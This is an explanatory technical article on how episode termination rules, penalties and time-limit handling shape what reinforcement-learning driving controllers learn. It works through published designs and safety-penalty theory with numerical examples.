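# Episode termination conditions as a safety mechanism in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

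## How a driving episode ends and what the controller learns from

An episode termination condition is a rule that cuts short a practice run in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers who train driving controllers this way put a simulated car through thousands of runs. They commonly end a run when the car drifts too far sideways, slows almost to a stop or comes too close to the car ahead. The simulator then returns the car to a starting position for the next run. These rules may work as a safety mechanism because the controller loses any reward it could have collected by driving on. Whether it learns to stay away from the limits depends on the size of the rewards and on how the learning code handles the last step of a run.

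*Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aradi, 2020) describes a reinforcement learner as one that must find out for itself which behaviour brings the most reward. Unlike a program in supervised learning, it has no examples of good and bad behaviour to study.

At every step, a controller that keeps a car in its lane receives an observation. For a simple car model, Aradi gives the minimum observation as the sideways distance from the centre line, the speed, and the angle between the car and the road. The controller returns an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The simulator then moves the car forward a fraction of a second and returns a reward, a single number that is higher the closer the car keeps to the centre and to its target speed. The controller, also called the policy, is the learned rule that turns observations into actions,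 usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a reset to an ending. In MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Path-Following Control*, a worked example for the Simulink simulation software, a step lasts a tenth of a second and an episode lasts at most 60 seconds, or 600 steps.

Training aims to maximize the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The designer picks a discount factor, γ, somewhat below 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward seven seconds away counts for about half. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum from that state onwards. If our car earns 1 per step and can hold its lane forever, the value of its state is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

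### Termination and truncation

No simulator runs for ever, so most learning algorithms use a shortcut called bootstrapping: they take one observed reward and let the current estimate of the next state's value stand in for all the rewards not yet seen. The shortcut needs a rule for the last step of an episode. A termination is an ending that the state itself causes, such as a crash, after which the learner counts no further reward. A truncation is an ending that a clock or a step limit causes, although the car could have driven on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the two learning targets, where r is the reward just received and V(s′) the estimated value of the next state:

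- after a termination, target = r
- after every other step, truncations included, target = r + γV(s′)

Suppose a time limit ends the episode while the car is in the middle of its lane. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Code that treats the timeout as a termination drops the second term and produces a target of 1, even though nothing was wrong with the car's driving.

The error spreads beyond the final step because the observation normally doesn't include the elapsed time. The same centred position appears many times with a high target and once per episode with a target of 1, so the estimate settles between the two. Pardo and colleagues point out that, to a learner that stays in one state for a whole episode of T steps, each step appears to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode. With that chance included in the sum above, the car's value settles at about 86 for 600-step episodes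 and about 50 for 100-step episodes. An error of that size matters when the design relies on comparing the value of future driving with a termination penalty, a one-off negative reward for triggering an ending rule, because 100-step episodes cut the driving value by about half.

Pardo and colleagues also tested the correct treatment, bootstrapping at timeouts, on a simulated one-legged robot. The robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant gains from the same change, especially for simulated robots that often reached the time limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice to bootstrap when an episode ends at a time limit, but not when it ends for any other reason.

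The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a crash. The target then includes 0.99 times the estimated value of the state after the crash, and no data will correct that estimate because no episode continues from there. A network trained only on undamaged cars may well estimate that value at close to 100.

For years, Gym, a widely used interface between learning code and simulators, encouraged the first mistake by returning a single flag, "done", for both kinds of ending. *Handling Time Limits*, a page in the documentation of Gym's successor, Gymnasium, shows the faulty line of code that resulted. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a common learning algorithm, handled the difference correctly in July 2022. Since version 0.26, the interface has returned a separate flag for each kind of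 ending.

A sideways limit could set either the termination flag or the truncation flag. Gymnasium lists a robot going out of bounds as a truncation because, the Farama Foundation reasons, the boundary is a physical restriction rather than part of the task. But for a lane-keeping car, staying in bounds is the task, and driving researchers mostly treat leaving the lane as a failure, which makes the limit a termination. A designer who added the limit only to save computing time could argue for bootstrapping instead, which Pardo and colleagues recommend whenever the environment itself does not cause the ending. However, they add that bootstrapping needs reliable value estimates and suggest stopping a run early when it enters a well-known state, whereas a car that has just crossed its sideways limit is in one of the least-known states.

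### The ending rules in published designs

Lateral deviation is the sideways distance between the car and its lane centre or reference path, and designers differ widely in how much they allow before ending an episode. *InDRiVE* (2025), which trains in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, ends the episode the first time the car crosses a lane marking. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), also in CARLA, allows one continuous second off the road and three in the wrong lane. *CaRL* (2025) ends the episode when the car leaves the drivable area, but allows it to be up to 30 metres from its planned route, a limit meant to catch wrong turns at intersections.

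A speed floor is a minimum speed below which the episode ends, either at once or after a set time. Without one, a car that has learned to stay parked can do so for whole episodes. Similarly, in one configuration, Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying upright. *Dreaming Across Towns* and *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) both end the episode after 10 seconds below 1 km/h. *InDRiVE* ends it after a minute below the same speed, and *CaRL* after 90 seconds without exceeding 0.1 m/s, presumably to leave time for red lights and queues.

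The controller again cannot see the clock, this time the one behind these timers. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* gives the controller camera features and five numbers, including the car's speed and lateral deviation. None of the five is the time since the car last moved. A car that stopped one second ago and a car that stopped nine seconds ago can therefore look identical to the controller, although the second car's episode is about to end, along with any chance of further reward.

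The following distance is the gap between the controlled car (the ego car) and the car in front (the lead car). Aradi mentions designs that end the run when the ego car gets too close to other cars, but most designs end it only when there is a collision. MathWorks combines all three rules, for sideways distance, speed and following distance, in one small design with limits of 1 m, 0.5 m/s and zero. The limit of zero on following distance is in effect a collision test.

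*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA. It lists the usual ways an episode ends, cites papers that use each one, and marks each ending as fatal or not. The counts below add up those citations to give a sense of how common each ending is. They are best read as minimums, since the review cites the papers as examples.

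| Ending | Papers cited | Fatal? | Typical threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | 58 | Yes | Any contact with a vehicle, person or object |
| Goal reached | 38 | No | Arrival at the destination |
| Deviation from lane or path | 29 | Yes | 2–3 m, or leaving the road |
| Timeout | 28 | No | 8 s for an intersection, 300 s for a route |
| Step limit | 13 | No | 800 to 3,000 steps |
| No movement | 11 | No | Over 30–60 s at or near standstill |
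| Traffic infraction | 8 | Yes | Running a red light or stop sign |
| Lane invasion | 5 | Yes | Crossing a lane marking |
| Opposite direction | 2 | Yes | Facing against traffic |

The table has no separate row for following distance. A few papers in the review include a safe gap as a reward term, so some designers discourage tailgating without ending the episode for it. Of the rules discussed here, the sideways limit is common, the minimum speed rule is much less common, and the distance rule is rare.

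No paper appears in both the timeout and step-limit rows, so at least 41 papers end episodes by a clock or a counter. The table doesn't record what the learning code did afterwards, but given the state of the tutorials in 2022, probably not all 41 bootstrapped correctly.

In the "fatal" column, Delavari and colleagues class standing still as non-fatal, which is sensible as a description of traffic because a stopped car has usually hurt nobody. The learning algorithm doesn't receive that label, however. It receives a reward and a flag, and if the flag reads "terminated", it counts no future reward after a minute at standstill, just as it counts none after a collision. Any difference between the two has to come from the penalty.

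### Why designers stop a run early

The oldest reason to end an episode early is to save simulation time, and the best accounts of it come from work on legged robots and animated characters. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements such as walking and backflips. A character that has fallen rarely resumes the movement. Without early endings, the first phase of training would consist largely of characters struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity to model those states. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) make the same argument for a humanoid robot in *Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human knowledge*. They end a run when the robot's pelvis drops below half a metre or its upper body touches the ground.

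*DeepMimic* reports that difficult movements often could not be learned with the default setup of a fixed starting state and fixed-length episodes. That comparison changes both how episodes start and how they end, so it gives little evidence about the effect of the endings alone. The driving equivalent of the fallen robot would be a car driving through a field beside the road.

Ending an episode also serves as a failure signal. In *DeepMimic*, the character gets zero reward for the rest of an episode once it has fallen, which discourages falling as long as the reward for staying up is positive. Some driving designs add a penalty. *CaRL* rewards progress along the route and has six endings that count as failures, but only collisions and red lights carry a penalty. If the car drives off the road, runs a stop sign, strays from the route or blocks traffic, it loses only the reward for the progress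 it could still have made. Aradi notes that some designers end the episode before an accident happens, for instance when the car points at too steep an angle to the track. This speeds up training because the controller gets the failure signal sooner, though he warns that such rules need careful design.

Lastly, a run may end because the simulation is no longer realistic. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains on recorded traffic and rewards the car for staying close to the position and speed of the expert driver in the recording. Near the expert's path, the other cars behave roughly as they would have in reality. Far from it, they still respond to the expert's recorded driving, not to the car being trained, and the reward is no longer meaningful, so the run ends. *DriveMLP* gives this ending the same fixed penalty as a collision or leaving the drivable area. A manoeuvre that was safe but unlike the expert's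 can therefore be penalised as heavily as a crash, even though the run ended because of a limitation of the simulator.

### What the endings leave out of the data

The controller gets no practice beyond the limit, apart from the single step that ends the episode. This mostly helps a walking robot, which would learn little after it has fallen. The reasoning applies less well to cars. A car 1.2 m from its lane centre is usually still on the road, and a moderate turn of the wheel would bring it back, but a controller trained with a 1 m limit has never practised that turn. If a gust of wind or a sensor fault puts the car there after training, the policy has to extrapolate.

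Designers can relax termination conditions so that the controller learns from a wider range of states. *Dreaming Across Towns* allows the car one second off the road, which gives it 20 steps of off-road experience before the episode ends. *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum* (2019), which trains animated characters, starts with tight limits around the reference movement and gradually relaxes them, so that the learner encounters states further from the reference once it can handle the closer ones.

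When episodes end early, more of the training data also comes from the moments just after a reset. If a controller early in training leaves its lane after two seconds, or 20 steps, then 10,000 steps of training contain 500 starts, and half of all samples come from the first second of an episode. A controller that lasts the full 600 steps makes about 17 starts in the same number of steps, and under 2% of its data comes from the first second.

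The harm depends on where the runs begin. Yang and colleagues warn that states close to a fixed start dominate the samples, but they count frequent resets as an advantage when the starts vary, because each reset then brings a new situation. The MathWorks example varies the car's starting position by up to half a metre either side of the centre, its heading by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and the lead car's position along the road, but the ego car always starts at 18 m/s. The controller therefore practises at low speed only if it brakes that far by itself.

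Ending an episode early also affects which failures researchers count. If a car drifts out of its lane while closing on a slower vehicle, a tight lateral limit might end the episode in the fourth second, before a collision that would have happened in the fifth. Statisticians call such failures competing events because the first to occur prevents the other from being observed. *InDRiVE* uses the same termination conditions in training and evaluation, so it records a lane crossing that would have led to a crash as a lane violation. A tighter lane limit can therefore reduce the number of recorded collisions without any change in the driving.

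Averages can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one car stays 0.2 m from the centre for 95 steps, then swerves, averages 0.6 m over the next five and exceeds the 1 m limit, which ends the episode. Its mean deviation over the steps it drove is 0.22 m. Another car weaves slightly, averaging 0.3 m from the centre over all 600 steps, and never comes near the limit. The first car has the lower mean deviation because the average excludes the 500 steps it missed, which would have begun with the car a metre off centre and heading outwards.

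## What theory says about penalties, endings and avoidance

A controller that maximizes reward learns to avoid an ending only if the ending is worth less than driving on. In the simplest case, a car earns the same reward r at every step for as long as it drives, and pays a termination penalty p if it ends the episode. With discount factor γ, driving on for ever is worth r/(1 − γ), while ending the episode now is worth −p. Ending is the better choice when

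r/(1 − γ) < −p

With γ = 0.99 and p = 10, the left side is 100r, so ending the episode is the better choice for any lasting reward below −0.1 per step. A car that loses 0.2 per step has an expected return of −20 if it drives on and −10 if it ends the episode by swerving out of its lane. Waiting 50 steps before swerving gives about −14, so the best plan is to swerve immediately.

The reward has to stay low for this to happen. A car that loses 0.2 per step for 50 steps, then nothing, loses about 8 in total, which is less than the penalty. A few seconds behind a slow lorry would not make a crash attractive, but a target speed the car can never reach in heavy traffic might.

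For a penalty p, the break-even reward is −p(1 − γ), which rises toward zero as the discount factor γ increases. At γ = 0.999, a penalty of 10 outweighs lasting losses only if they are smaller than 0.01 per step. Mishandled timeouts lower the break-even reward. In 100-step episodes, they halve the apparent value of driving on, and the break-even reward falls from −0.1 to about −0.2.

Real rewards change from step to step, so the general comparison is between −p and the value of the best driving from the car's current state.

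### Endings without a penalty

If p is zero, ending the episode has a value of exactly zero, so it deters the controller only if the future rewards the controller would lose are positive on balance. *CaRL* relies on this loss of future reward for most of its failure endings.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly will avoid the end of all reward if rewards run from 0 to 1, because receiving no more reward is then the worst possible outcome. If rewards run from −1 to 0, it is the best possible outcome, so the agent seeks it.

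Two similar lane-keeping rewards can give a car opposite incentives to end an episode. Let e be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres. One designer gives a reward of 1 − e per step and another gives −e. If episodes never ended, the two rewards would produce the same driving, because subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by 100. But the value after an episode ends is zero under both rewards. A car that averages 0.3 m from the centre therefore loses about 70 by leaving the lane under the first reward, but avoids a loss of about 30 under the second. The second designer would need to add 100 to the termination penalty to restore the first designer's incentive.

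### Doomed states and the size of the penalty

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work out how large a penalty needs to be when rewards vary. They start from a failure set, the states the car must never enter, such as every position more than 1 m from the lane centre.

A car is in a doomed state when it hasn't failed yet but no action can prevent failure. Suppose it drifts outwards at 2 m/s, and full steering can reduce that sideways speed by 5 m/s every second. The car needs 0.4 m to stop drifting, so once it is more than 0.6 m out, no steering can keep it inside the 1 m limit. A state is viable if some way of driving from it avoids failure forever, and Massiani and colleagues call the set of all viable states the viability kernel.

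Their main assumption is that a doomed car fails within a bounded number of steps, T, whatever it does. In the lane example, a doomed car can delay failure for at most about 0.9 seconds, so T is roughly ten at ten steps a second. They also assume deterministic dynamics, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result.

Under these assumptions, a finite threshold p* provably exists. With any penalty above it, every optimal controller avoids failure from every viable state and achieves the highest return possible for a safe controller. A larger penalty lowers the value of every doomed state, because the car will incur the penalty within T steps, but it does not change the value of safe driving, which never incurs it. Once the penalty is large enough, every step into a doomed state is worse than a step that avoids one, and raising the penalty further does not change the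 best policy.

The threshold they give is

p* = [R_d × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low] / γ^T

where

- R_d is the highest reward per step in a doomed state
- R_out is the highest reward for a step that leaves the viability kernel or starts outside it
- R_in is the lowest reward for a step that stays inside it
- V_low is the value of the best safe driving from the worst viable state.

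With γ = 0.99 and T = 10, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_low is at least 0 and the threshold is at most about 13. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, V_low could be as low as −100, which would raise the threshold to about 112. That figure is pessimistic, because V_low is −100 only if even the best safe driving loses 1 at every step. If the car can recover from any viable state while losing a total of 5, a penalty of about 7 is enough.

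The time to failure matters most when it is long compared with the controller's planning horizon. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that loses reward while it crosses a shelf to the safe far end, and gains reward while it falls off the near edge. By their formula, keeping the robot on the shelf requires a penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 39 if it lasts three. One unit is the time in which discounting cuts a reward's weight to about 37%. Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalize the one that comes first.

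A penalty at the lane edge arrives sooner after the mistake than a penalty at the crash, so a smaller one is enough. This is probably the best theoretical argument for ending an episode at the lane edge instead of waiting for the crash.

The choice of rewards can also raise the penalty threshold. In a second example, a simulated satellite has to hold a target distance without crashing or drifting out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If it gets a reward only at the target, any penalty above zero is enough. If it gets 1 per step for being near the target distance regardless of its speed, it can still collect reward after failure has become unavoidable, and the penalty has to reach 111. If it instead loses 1 per step for moving fast, and loses more for using its thruster, the penalty has to reach 136. Driving rewards often have both features. The car keeps getting a speed reward while it slides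 out of its lane, and it loses reward for the hard steering it would use to recover.

Larger penalties do no harm in the theorem, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice an enormous one can lead to poor exploration and an ill-conditioned numerical problem. A network that has to fit a value of −10,000 just outside the lane has little precision left to distinguish 70 from 75 inside it, which is the difference between adequate and good lane keeping. They recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough, although they admit that designers often can't obtain the numbers the formula requires.

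### A bound for the terminal cost

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) reaches a similar threshold with a shorter proof. Its example is a car that approaches a pedestrian too fast to stop, so a collision is certain before it happens. The paper assumes that a violation follows within H steps of an unsafe action. It models a violation as a state that the car can never leave and where it receives a penalty C at every step. The proof compares the highest return possible after an unsafe action with the lowest possible after a safe one.

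1. After an unsafe action, the car earns at most r_max per step for H steps and then pays C per step for ever. The discounted total is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the car can avoid violations for ever, so the total is at least r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The safe action is better whenever the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

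C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The car receives a penalty of C at every later step, so the equivalent one-off penalty is C/(1 − γ), or 100C when γ = 0.99. A designer who uses C from the formula as a one-off termination penalty will set the penalty 100 times too low.

The table gives the one-off penalty that the bound requires with γ = 0.99.

| Steps from unsafe action to violation | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
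| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11 | 111 |
| 50 | 65 | 165 |
| 100 | 173 | 273 |

The figures for ten steps are within about 2 of those in *Safe Value Functions*. The two papers count the steps around a failure slightly differently.

A constant bonus for every step survived moves a design from the right-hand column towards the left-hand one. Standard test tasks for simulated walking robots include such an "alive bonus", and Thomas and colleagues removed it from their tests so that the task reward would not already encode the safety goal.

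The figures grow down the table because a doomed car has more time to collect rewards and because discounting weakens a penalty many steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 that is 100 steps away counts for only about 3.7 in a decision made now, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If the designer doubles the number of steps per second without changing γ, the same penalty is 200 steps away and counts for about 1.3. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of a penalty 100 steps ahead is close to zero.

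Discounting can make a penalty too weak when the decision that makes a failure unavoidable comes long before the failure itself. Distance alone doesn't have this effect, because a car that is 100 steps from the lane edge and can still steer back at step 90 loses nothing by ignoring the edge for now. The gap between decision and failure is usually under a second for a sideways limit, but it can be several seconds for a fast car approaching a stationary queue, so a collision penalty of the same size deters less.

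Two ending rules together can also make termination unavoidable. Suppose our car has stopped behind a broken-down vehicle with no room to pass, in a design that ends the episode after ten seconds below the speed floor. The car can only wait for the timer or drive into the vehicle ahead. The theorems don't apply here, because they cover only states from which some safe course exists. If both endings carry the same penalty, then by the inequality at the start of this section, the controller prefers to wait when the reward is above the break-even level and to collide immediately when it is below.

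### Ending the episode at the first violation

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) enforces a constraint by ending the episode. It starts from a constrained decision process, in which the controller must maximize its total reward over a fixed number of steps while keeping a separate total, the cost, within a budget. For a lane-keeping car, the cost could rise by 1 for each step beyond the sideways limit, with a budget of zero.

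The early-terminated decision process built from this keeps the same road, car and rewards. But as soon as the accumulated cost exceeds the budget, the car moves to an end state that it can't leave and receives a termination reward r_e, which the designer sets. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without a separate constraint, so standard algorithms apply.

Sun and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same best policy if r_e is low enough. A policy that stays within the budget never triggers the ending, so it collects the same rewards in both. A policy that breaks the budget collects its rewards up to that point plus r_e. Lowering r_e therefore reduces the total reward only for policies that break the budget, until the best compliant policy has the highest total. The proof does not discount rewards. In a 600-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1, breaking the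 budget can gain a policy at most 600, so any r_e below −600 is certain to be low enough. Much milder values may be enough in practice. Sun and colleagues used −1 or −10 in their experiments, and they warn that an extreme value can make the controller overcautious.

The equivalence depends on r_e. If a designer ends episodes at the lane edge and leaves r_e at zero, the resulting early-terminated process is not guaranteed to have the same best policy as the constrained problem. If ordinary driving earns negative rewards, the best policy may well be to leave the lane to end the episode.

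Sun and colleagues also argue that a controller need not learn what to do after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. Leaving out those states saves training time. For small problems with deterministic dynamics, they compare worst-case regret (the reward a learner gives up while still learning) with and without early endings. If S_c of the S states are violations, early endings can reduce this regret by a factor of at least S/(S − S_c + 1). With 1,000 states, of which 400 are violations, the factor is about 1.7.

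That calculation assumes that a car can never leave the violating states once it enters them. The assumption suits a robot in lava, one of the test settings, but is a poor fit for a car 1.2 m from its lane centre, which could steer back and keep driving.

Budgets above zero bring back the hidden-timer problem, because the right action depends on how much of the budget is left. Sun and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget and the remaining time to what the controller observes. They also tried setting the budget to zero and ending the episode at the first cost. This worked well in their tests, but they point out that it must fail when the goal lies beyond a forbidden strip and the budget allows one crossing, because a controller whose episodes end at the strip never learns what to do on the other side. A car that has to cross a lane marking to get round a parked van has the same problem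 if the first crossing ends its episode.

### Noise, disturbances and imperfect driving

An optimal controller in a deterministic world gains nothing by leaving a margin. If the limit is 1 m from the lane centre and cutting a corner at 0.99 m saves time, the best policy does so. In use, a gust of wind or an error in the position estimate would carry the car over the limit.

When failure is partly a matter of chance, the controller weighs the expected penalty against the reward for speed. Suppose one driving style earns 1 per step and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure at each step. A more careful style earns 0.9 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 15, the faster style is worth about 89.6 and the careful one about 89.0. The controller therefore does better with the style that fails ten times as often, even though the penalty is above the threshold of 13 calculated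 earlier for a world without noise. The careful style is worth more only if the penalty exceeds about 23.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty for random environments. Their tasks have no discounting and end either at a goal or in a failure, and they call a policy safe if it has the lowest failure probability that any policy can reach. That probability may still be high. A penalty is sufficient if it is at least as bad as the worst ordinary reward and larger than

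(R_max − R_min) × D/C

Here D is the longest expected time to an ending under any policy that is sure to reach one. C measures control. Each pair of policies has a state where switching from one to the other most changes the chance of avoiding failure, and C is the smallest of these changes across all pairs. In a deterministic task, C is 1. With D = 600 and rewards spanning a range of 1, the penalty then has to exceed 600, or 6,000 if noise reduces C to 0.1. In a small grid world where random moves sometimes replaced the chosen ones, the penalty their algorithm learned grew as random moves became more frequent. They also found that penalties larger than necessary slowed learning.

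Thomas and colleagues outline an extension of their bound to random dynamics, in which an action counts as safe if its eventual risk of failure is below some level p. However, even safe actions sometimes lead to failure and incur the penalty C, so raising C lowers the value of both safe and risky actions. Their formula requires q × γ^H to be greater than p, where q is the chance that a risky action leads to failure within H steps. They also note that q can't exceed p, which contradicts that requirement when γ is below 1. The bound could still work if the risky actions were much riskier than the safe ones, but actions seldom divide so clearly on a road with wind and other traffic.

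A designer also cannot use the penalty to set a chosen level of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a controller can either stay put for a reward of 0 or collect a reward of 1 and then fail. The designer allows it to choose failure with a probability of up to 0.1. With their discount factor, the best choice is always to fail if the penalty is below 10 and always to stay put if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the two options are worth the same, so every mixture of them is equally good, including certain failure. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in environments where no state is entirely safe, and they suggest other methods for those cases.

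Randomness in the controller's own actions can lead it to learn a safer path. In a textbook exercise, a learner crosses a grid beside a cliff and occasionally takes a random step. An algorithm that estimates the value of its actual behavior, random steps included, learns a path away from the edge, while one that estimates the value of optimal behavior learns the shorter path along the edge.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) examines a more general form of this effect. Entropy regularization, which many common learning algorithms use, gives the policy a bonus for spreading its choices over several actions. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. Near a limit, fewer actions are safe, so a policy that avoids failure gets a smaller bonus there and tends to keep its distance. The researchers trained a simulated pendulum without noise,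 rewarding it for leaning towards 40 degrees and penalizing it for passing 90. They then randomly disturbed its actions in 100 test episodes for each setting. Pendulums trained at higher temperatures stood more upright and withstood stronger disturbances.

However, the bonus weakens the earlier guarantee. A policy trained with it gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty rules out unsafe actions entirely. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, but the threshold rises with the temperature, so any fixed penalty becomes too small at a high enough temperature. Higher temperatures can also make a policy too cautious. In some training runs, a hopping robot learned to stand still and collect its reward for staying upright.

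None of these results covers what a car does once it has crossed the limit, where the controller has had no training. A designer can set the limit well short of the real danger, for example at 1 m when the road edge is at 1.8 m, but the extra 0.8 m helps only if the controller can recover within it.

A designer who wants the controller to practise recovery can apply the penalty at the limit and let the episode continue. Massiani and colleagues note that their theorem still holds in that case, but with a higher threshold, because the car can keep collecting rewards after it has failed. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold rises from about 13 to about 112. When rewards are positive, ending the episode therefore acts as an extra penalty, here about 99, which the designer has to add if the episode continues.

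### From the best policy to a trained network

The theorems describe the best possible policy, but training may not find it. A neural network uses the same weights to estimate values inside and outside the lane, so fitting a very low value just outside can distort its estimates for safe positions nearby. A table with a separate entry for every state avoids this problem. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for neural network controllers. Thomas and colleagues' proof uses the worst case across several predictions of what the car will do next, but their working algorithm uses the average because the worst case made the controller too cautious to explore.

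Early in training, a controller can get a higher return by leaving the lane even when the best policy is to keep driving. Suppose the reward is 1 − 2e per step, where e is the distance from the lane centre in metres, the penalty for leaving the lane is 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A skilled controller that stays within 0.1 m of the centre can expect a return of at least 80 if it keeps driving. A beginner that weaves along at an average of 0.65 m loses 0.3 per step and can expect −30, whereas leaving the lane immediately gives −10. Until its steering improves, the beginner does better by ending the episode, and the more often it does so, the less practice it gets at steering.

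## What published reward and termination rules imply when the numbers are worked out

Many papers publish enough of their reward and termination rules for a reader to calculate whether driving on earns more reward than ending the episode. The calculation shows which behaviour a design favours, but not what a trained controller did, because training may stop before it finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, or may never reach the states where the incentive is wrong.

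### A path-following controller

The path-following example from MathWorks ends an episode when lateral deviation exceeds 1 m, speed drops below 0.5 m/s or the gap to the lead car falls below zero. The car has to hold 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) in the centre of its lane and slow down behind a slower lead car. Its reward at each step of a tenth of a second is

r = −(0.1e² + 0.5u² + 0.01w² + 0.1a²) − 10F + 2H + M

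where

- e is the lateral deviation in metres
- u is the steering angle at the previous step, in radians
- w is the difference between the car's speed and its target speed, in m/s
- a is the acceleration at the previous step, in m/s²
- F is 1 if an ending rule has just ended the episode, otherwise 0
- H is 1 if the car is within 0.1 m of the lane centre, otherwise 0
- M is 1 if the car is within 1 m/s of its target speed, otherwise 0.

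A perfect step earns 3, so a full episode of 600 perfect steps earns 1,800. The termination penalty of 10 equals the reward for a little over three perfect steps, or a third of a second of driving.

No real episode reaches 1,800. The car starts at 18 m/s and can gain at most 2 m/s each second, so it spends about five seconds below its target speed and can typically score about 1,720 at best. Training stops when the average of five test runs reaches 1,600. If four runs score 1,720, the fifth needs only 1,120, which it could collect in about 40 seconds, so a controller could meet the stopping threshold even if one of its five runs ended in a crash.

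The example's code doesn't set a discount factor, but MathWorks' *rlDDPGAgentOptions* lists a default of 0.99 for this algorithm. MathWorks' *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) Agent* confirms that the algorithm counts no reward after a terminal state. Perfect driving therefore has a discounted return of 300, and a car that ends the episode loses that 300 and incurs the 10-point penalty. For a skilled controller, the penalty is about 3% of the total loss.

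The table shows the value of several driving styles, assuming the car could maintain each one forever. Ending the episode is worth about −10, plus the ordinary rewards for the last few steps.

| Driving style | Reward per step | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centred, 28 m/s | 3.00 | 300 |
| Centred, 18 m/s | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.3 m off centre, 28 m/s | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.3 m off centre, 18 m/s | −1.01 | −101 |
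| Centred, 0.5 m/s | −5.56 | −556 |

The break-even reward is again −0.1 per step. A car that earns neither bonus falls below that when its speed is more than about 3 m/s off target, and most episodes start 10 m/s off. A controller early in training that stays near 18 m/s and can't yet hold the centre of the lane would therefore get a higher total reward by swerving out of the lane. The best driving from the same starting speed earns about 230, so the incentive disappears once the controller can steer and accelerate properly.

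The trained controller that MathWorks supplies got past this stage. In the published run, it reaches its target speed, cuts its lateral deviation sharply within the first second and then stays within 0.05 m of the centre. But we can't tell from one successful controller how often training gets stuck.

### The speed floor

At 0.5 m/s, the speed error alone costs about 7.6 per step. Suppose the road ahead is clear, the car stays centred and it accelerates at the full 2 m/s². It needs about 137 steps, or nearly 14 seconds, to reach 28 m/s. With a discount factor of 0.99, the parts of the sum are

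- speed error: −252
- acceleration: −30
- bonus for staying centred on the way: +149
- reward after reaching the target speed: +77.

Recovery has a return of about −56. If the car brakes slightly instead, the episode ends on the next step, and the car receives the penalty of 10, a further penalty of 7.6 for its speed error, and the centring bonus of 2. The total is about −16, so ending the episode is better than recovering by about 40.

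The sum assumes that the car accelerates instantly. MathWorks gives the model a longitudinal time constant of half a second. If acceleration lags behind its command by that much, recovery is worth only about −80. The penalty would have to exceed about 50 without the lag, or 75 with it, for recovery to be the better choice.

The discount factor matters even more. At 0.995, the same recovery without the lag would be worth about +170, because the good driving at the end is discounted less. A designer could therefore remove this incentive by raising the discount factor, without changing the penalty or the speed floor.

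The wrong incentive exists only in a narrow range of speeds, below roughly 1.5 m/s. Above that, driving on is worth more than braking until the rule ends the episode, partly because a faster car has to brake for longer and loses reward at every step.

The car may rarely reach this range. From 18 m/s, it needs almost six seconds of full braking to slow to the floor. An untrained network with outputs near zero would command a deceleration of only 0.5 m/s², because MathWorks scales the output to between −3 and 2 m/s². Slowing to the floor would then take 35 seconds, and a controller that can't steer yet would probably leave the lane long before that.

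The floor causes a different problem behind a stationary car. The example defines a safe distance of 1.4 seconds times the controlled car's speed, plus 10 m. When the gap is smaller than that, the target speed is the lower of the lead car's speed and 28 m/s, so it is zero behind a stopped car. A controller that brakes correctly earns nearly full reward until the controlled car's speed drops below 0.5 m/s, when the episode ends and the controller receives the failure penalty.

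A controller would earn more by creeping into the stopped car in front than by stopping behind it. At just over 0.5 m/s, it is within 1 m/s of its target speed, so it keeps both bonuses and earns almost 3 per step. If it starts 10 m behind the stopped car, it can creep for 20 seconds before contact, which is worth about 260, compared with about −7 for stopping.

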